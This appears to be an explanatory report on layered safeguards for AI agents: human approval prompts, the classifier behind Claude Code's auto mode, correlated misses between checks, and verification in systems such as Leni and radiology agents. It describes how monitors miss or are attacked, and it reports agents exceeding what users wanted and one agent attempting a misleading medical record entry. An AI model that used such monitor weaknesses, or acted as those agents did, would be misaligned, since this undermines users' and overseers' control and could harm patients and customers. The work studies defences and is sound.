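Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area and lists the files it has changed, created or deleted. The user then accepts or rejects the changes. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

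The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks after seeing the list of changes. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS held these changes back for the user to review, but no users took part in the test, and a person might have accepted the changes for the same reason the agent did.

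On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of permission prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. A script answered every prompt with "allow", so the result shows that people would have fewer prompts to answer but doesn't show whether they would make better decisions.

### Planted requests and rotation

A company could also test its reviewers by planting requests that they ought to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues list this among their remedies and suggest that a missed test could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic's study shows that planted requests can measure inattention, but it doesn't show that they reduce it, because each tester saw only one and the answer had no consequences.

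A few planted requests are also too few to judge an individual reviewer. Suppose the airline plants five forbidden refunds and retrains anyone who approves one or more. A good reviewer, who catches 90% of forbidden refunds, would have a 41% chance of approving at least one. The results are more reliable when pooled across a team. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge performance.

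Rotation moves reviewers to other work before a habit sets in. Both Mitchell and colleagues and the *Habituation at the Gate* study recommend it, but neither tested it. Going by Anthropic's figures, if rotation only returned reviewers to the start of a session, they would block only about 17% of dangerous commands, up from 5%. A new reviewer may also know less about the task. The airline might do better to give each supervisor a short batch of refunds with the booking details attached than to keep swapping supervisors.

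*Habituation at the Gate* also proposes a second check on reviewers who approve many submissions in a row. This could work for code review, where fewer than half of reviews end in approval, but it would work badly for permission prompts. A careful reviewer who rightly approves 97% of prompts has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row.

Other proposals deal with the reviewer's incentives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the approval and that employers drop targets that reward speed. These changes are the most direct answer to time pressure, since a supervisor with a refund quota has a reason not to look closely. They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. They base these measures on earlier research on automation and call for tests with agents, but report none of their own.

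### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

A classifier doesn't get tired, and Anthropic has measured one more thoroughly than anyone has measured rotation or planted tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Searches, file reads and edits within the user's project run without a check. For most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it.

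This version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A user who reviews the action themselves has an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant.

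Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later helped Anthropic strengthen the classifier by designing attacks against it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the gain did not come only from fixing known examples. The attacks were artificial, though, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Even the early version would be a large improvement for a user who approves everything, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could be worse for someone who reads every request carefully. The company made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They should have more time to review those changes properly now that the routine prompts are gone.

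## Using several mitigations together

A classifier and a person together should catch more harmful actions than either does alone, but a second safeguard adds much less than its own accuracy suggests when it shares a weakness with the first. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual advice to stack several independent controls so that each covers the others' failures, but safeguards in the same agent often share a weakness.

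### Do misses multiply?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if layers miss harmful actions independently, the chance that all of them miss is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. Independence means that one layer's miss gives no information about whether the next will miss too.

Anthropic's experiment with professional testers allows a check of this premise, because the testers and the auto mode classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The published totals are enough to fill in every cell:

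| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands. If their misses were independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they blocked six. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

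Blocking whatever either the classifier or the reviewer rejects raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors were independent, the rate would have been 90.5%, which is only slightly better, because a reviewer who catches so little can't add much to any classifier.

How the two decisions are combined matters far more. If a person can overrule the classifier, so that a command is stopped only when both reject it, the catch rate falls to 137 out of 1,053, or 13.0%. Claude Code does hand decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, when it returns to manual approvals.

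The testers weren't reviewing the classifier's decisions, though, so neither combined figure predicts how well people would do if they were. They might look harder at commands the classifier flagged, or trust it and look less hard at the rest. Even so, adding blocks can't lower the catch rate, but a reviewer who is allowed to remove them can undo most of the protection.

### Which checks miss the same actions

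Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between different kinds of check. The test used 560 actions that an agent should never carry out. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges. These are the miss rates for two of the pairs:

| Pair | Each alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
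|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate of the layers)

The average here is the geometric mean, so the two judges were equivalent to ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, any two of the main judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

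Using a judge from another company didn't help much. A DeepSeek model overlapped with the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, but also among accurate models. Two strong judges may therefore miss the same errors even if they come from different companies.

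A layer that is independent of the others can still miss a lot. The rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, which they weren't written to target. When the developers added rules for the cloud, the rule layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it didn't catch any more of the actions that a set of three judges had missed. Developers should therefore measure how much a new check catches that the existing ones miss.

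Yang's results also depend on the test set. On commands collected by another team, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the checks, and one who knew the rules could look for actions that get past both the rules and the judges.

### How a check changes the odds

A check can also be judged by how much an acceptance should raise confidence in an output. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the rule in terms of odds, the number of right outputs for each wrong one:

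odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate for right outputs / acceptance rate for wrong outputs)

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, of which 55 are right. A check accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so it passes 44 right and 9 wrong. The odds that an output is right rise fourfold, from 55:45 to 44:9, and 83% of the accepted outputs are right.

A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would pass about 35 right outputs and 2 wrong ones, so 95% of the outputs that passed would be right. The two checks together would reject 20 of the original 55 right outputs.

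If the second check only repeats the first one's verdicts, it accepts everything the first one accepted, so its ratio is 1 and the figure stays at 83%. More generally, Aksu proves that no number of checks based on the same evidence can beat the best single decision based on that evidence.

Some real checks have a ratio close to 1 even on the first run. In the older block-stacking test described by Samani and Atkeson, GPT-4 accepted 54 of 55 valid plans but also 38 of 45 invalid ones. The ratio was about 1.16, so keeping only the accepted plans raised the share of valid plans from 55% to only 59%.

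Correlated errors also limit how much information repeated judgments provide. If n judgments have errors with a correlation of γ, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent judgments. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 in a verifier's errors on eight answers to the same question from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. At that correlation, the eight judgments provided about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

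The odds rule follows from Bayes' theorem, so it needs no experimental confirmation as long as its assumptions hold. Aksu has tested *Maestro Order*, a harness based on the rule, only in simulation. The simulations show that the software follows the theory, but not that real models would reach the same reliability or that the harness would allocate computation well.

### Measuring each part of one system

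Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, tried to separate the effects of verification, specialist models and scaffolding, meaning the prompts, planning and other structure around the model. The system was Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, in the version that customers were using in March and April 2026. Dastidar founded and runs the company that sells it. The main model was Claude Opus 4.6:

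| Benchmark | Model alone | With scaffolding | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench: 400 spreadsheet tasks | 80.25% | 89.75% | 91.25% |
| GAIA: 165 tasks needing several tools | about 60% | about 74% | 75.2% |
| BullshitBench: 100 questions with a false premise | 87% | not separated | 97% |

Scaffolding accounts for most of the gain on the first two benchmarks, and the verification step adds only 1.5 points to the spreadsheet score. The GAIA scaffolding figure includes about four points from a small specialist model that chooses which larger model handles each step. These differences are approximate because the GAIA figures for the model alone and with scaffolding are internal estimates, and the spreadsheet baseline comes from a public leaderboard.

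In another system, the rule-based check mattered most. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) tested exercise plans for 300 profiles of people with cancer. A model judged 99% of the full system's plans safe. This share fell by 37 percentage points without the rule-based audit and repair, by 22.7 without the model-based safety review, and by 17 without retrieval. It is probably easier to write rules for exercise limits than for the intended result of a spreadsheet edit.

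Removing one part at a time measures what it adds to the others, so these figures don't show how well any part would work alone. The measured effect also depends on the score used. When *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) removed the code that approves actions, the agent completed just as many tasks but broke policy more often, so counting only completed tasks would have missed the benefit of the approval code.

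### Checking a result with separate code

In Leni's spreadsheet check, two safeguards support each other. The agent writes formulas using a library that doesn't calculate them, so it can't see their results. A separate program, LibreOffice, recalculates the workbook, and other code reads the values back. A small specialist model then compares them with the task. If a formula gives an unexpected result, the agent receives that result and can correct the formula.

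The check ran on 397 tasks, 40 of which had an error. It flagged eight of the 40, and the agent repaired six. It never flagged a correct workbook. The gain is the share of wrong results, times the share of those caught, times the share of those repaired:

40/397 × 8/40 × 6/8 = 1.5%

The recalculation gave exact values, but a model still had to check whether they were what the user wanted, and it missed 32 errors. There were no false alarms, so no damage to correct work had to be subtracted from the gain.

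When Dastidar gave the comparison to the model that had written the formulas, it rescued only two tasks, while the small model had rescued six. That agrees with *Verification Mirage* (2026), which found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers to medical image questions than other models' wrong answers. But Dastidar ran the swap only once. The small model had also been trained for the job, so either its training or its independence could explain the difference.

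The short program that checks the airport rota for illegal rest gaps helps the solver in the same way. But if the same model writes both the program and the solver's formulation from the same misreading, the program can accept a wrong answer.

Using a different programming language only modestly reduces the risk that two wrong specifications agree. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming problems into formal specifications. Two wrong specifications in the same language agreed 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. When the languages differed, they agreed 21.9% and 5.7% of the time.

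### A flight change with all five safeguards

Suppose an airline customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move from Tuesday to Thursday as cheaply as possible, and has to land before noon. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on these tickets, but it does allow the customer to upgrade the cabin first. With illustrative costs of five seconds per model call, the safeguards might add:

| Safeguard | What happens | Extra model calls | Extra time |
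|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | A plan puts the upgrade before the flight change | 1 | 5 s |
| Retrieval | The agent reads the current fare rules | 1 | 5 s |
| Solver | A program finds the cheapest suitable flight | 1 | 5 s |
| Verifier | Rules check both writes, and a model compares each with the request | 2 | 10 s |
| Approval gate | A supervisor approves the charge | 0 | 20 min |

If the unprotected agent needs five calls, the safeguards raise that to ten. The agent's own work then takes 50 seconds instead of 25, but the customer waits more than 20 minutes, nearly all of it for the supervisor. Each rejection by the model-based verifier adds at least two calls, one to revise the action and one to recheck it.

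The plan and the rule gate can support each other. In a run by Zhang and colleagues, an agent tried to change the flights before upgrading the cabin, and the rule gate correctly blocked the change. A plan with the steps in the right order avoids that block, and the gate protects the airline if the plan is wrong.

Suppose the planner writes "find the cheapest Thursday flight" and leaves out the noon deadline. The agent retrieves the right fare rules. The solver correctly picks the cheapest flight, which costs $90 more than the original and lands at 3pm, over one that costs $150 more and lands at 11am. The rule gate allows the change because the fare rules don't cover the customer's arrival deadline. If the model-based verifier receives only the plan, it has no basis for rejecting the flight. The supervisor sees "Thursday flight, $90" and approves the change.

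The customer still gets the wrong flight even with all five safeguards in place. More checks of the plan wouldn't help, because the plan doesn't include the deadline. Sending the customer's original message to the solver step could prevent the mistake, and sending it to the verifier and the supervisor would give them a chance to catch it.

### When false blocks reach a person

A strict verifier can make human review worse. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A verifier flags nine of the harmful ones, and a supervisor makes the final decision on every flagged action. The supervisor gets about 19 requests if the verifier also flags 1% of the harmless actions, and 108 if it flags 10% of them.

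At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a reviewer stops 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% of those that come later. If the harmful requests were spread evenly through the queue, the supervisor would stop about 1.5 of them in the shorter queue and about one in the longer queue. If the verifier's decisions had been final, it would have stopped all nine. A supervisor who knew that a verifier had flagged the requests might do better, but probably not if most of the flags were wrong.

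High rates of false blocks occur in practice. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt et al., 2026) tested six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on simulated hospital records. Between 64 and 68% of the blocked actions would not have broken any of the study's standards. The harness returned all blocked actions to the agent for revision, with no detectable drop in the share of tasks completed correctly. If it had sent them to a radiologist instead, about two in three would have been false alarms.

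It therefore makes sense to let the agent try a safer action first, if it has enough guidance to find one. In He and colleagues' system, a blocked agent can consult a plan that a program has already checked against the policy. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), an agent whose verifier only rejected plans, without offering guidance, took no hazardous actions but often gave up on tasks it could have solved.

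A second automatic check can also reduce false blocks. *CARE* (2026) checks an agent's commands with fixed rules and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. This cut the rate of false blocks from 1.82% to 0.91% but raised the average time per command from 0.34 to 2.32 milliseconds.

### When everyone reads the same outdated document

In the earlier refund example, the agent found last year's policy in the search index and refunded a ticket that was no longer refundable. A model-based verifier that searches the same index could find the same page and accept the refund. If the approval request quotes that page, the supervisor may approve the refund too. For this error, the verifier's acceptance is not evidence that the refund is correct, even if the verifier is accurate on other cases.

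Eminovic and colleagues tested a similar situation. In 43 of their 48 scenarios, one version included a document with a plausible but misleading statement, such as an outside letter naming the wrong side of the body. The model-based checker could read all the same documents as the agent. Across all scenarios, at least one serious error occurred in 19.4% of runs with access permissions only, 16.7% with rules added, and 13.2% with both the rules and the checker. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance.

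The agents usually found the relevant information but misjudged it. They opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not they later made an error, and 58% of their wrong statements cited it. A checker that reads the same document may misjudge it in the same way.

A rule that checks something other than the text can avoid this. In one run, a CT scan showed a blood clot in a patient's lungs, and there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctors. According to a report on the previous day's chest X-ray, a different finding had been passed on by phone. GLM-5.3 tried to list the X-ray finding as communicated in the CT scan's record, which could have suggested that the doctors already knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the entry and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot.

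For the airline, a live lookup of the current cancellation rule would give the verifier evidence that the agent's documents lack, unless the lookup and the documents rely on the same outdated file.
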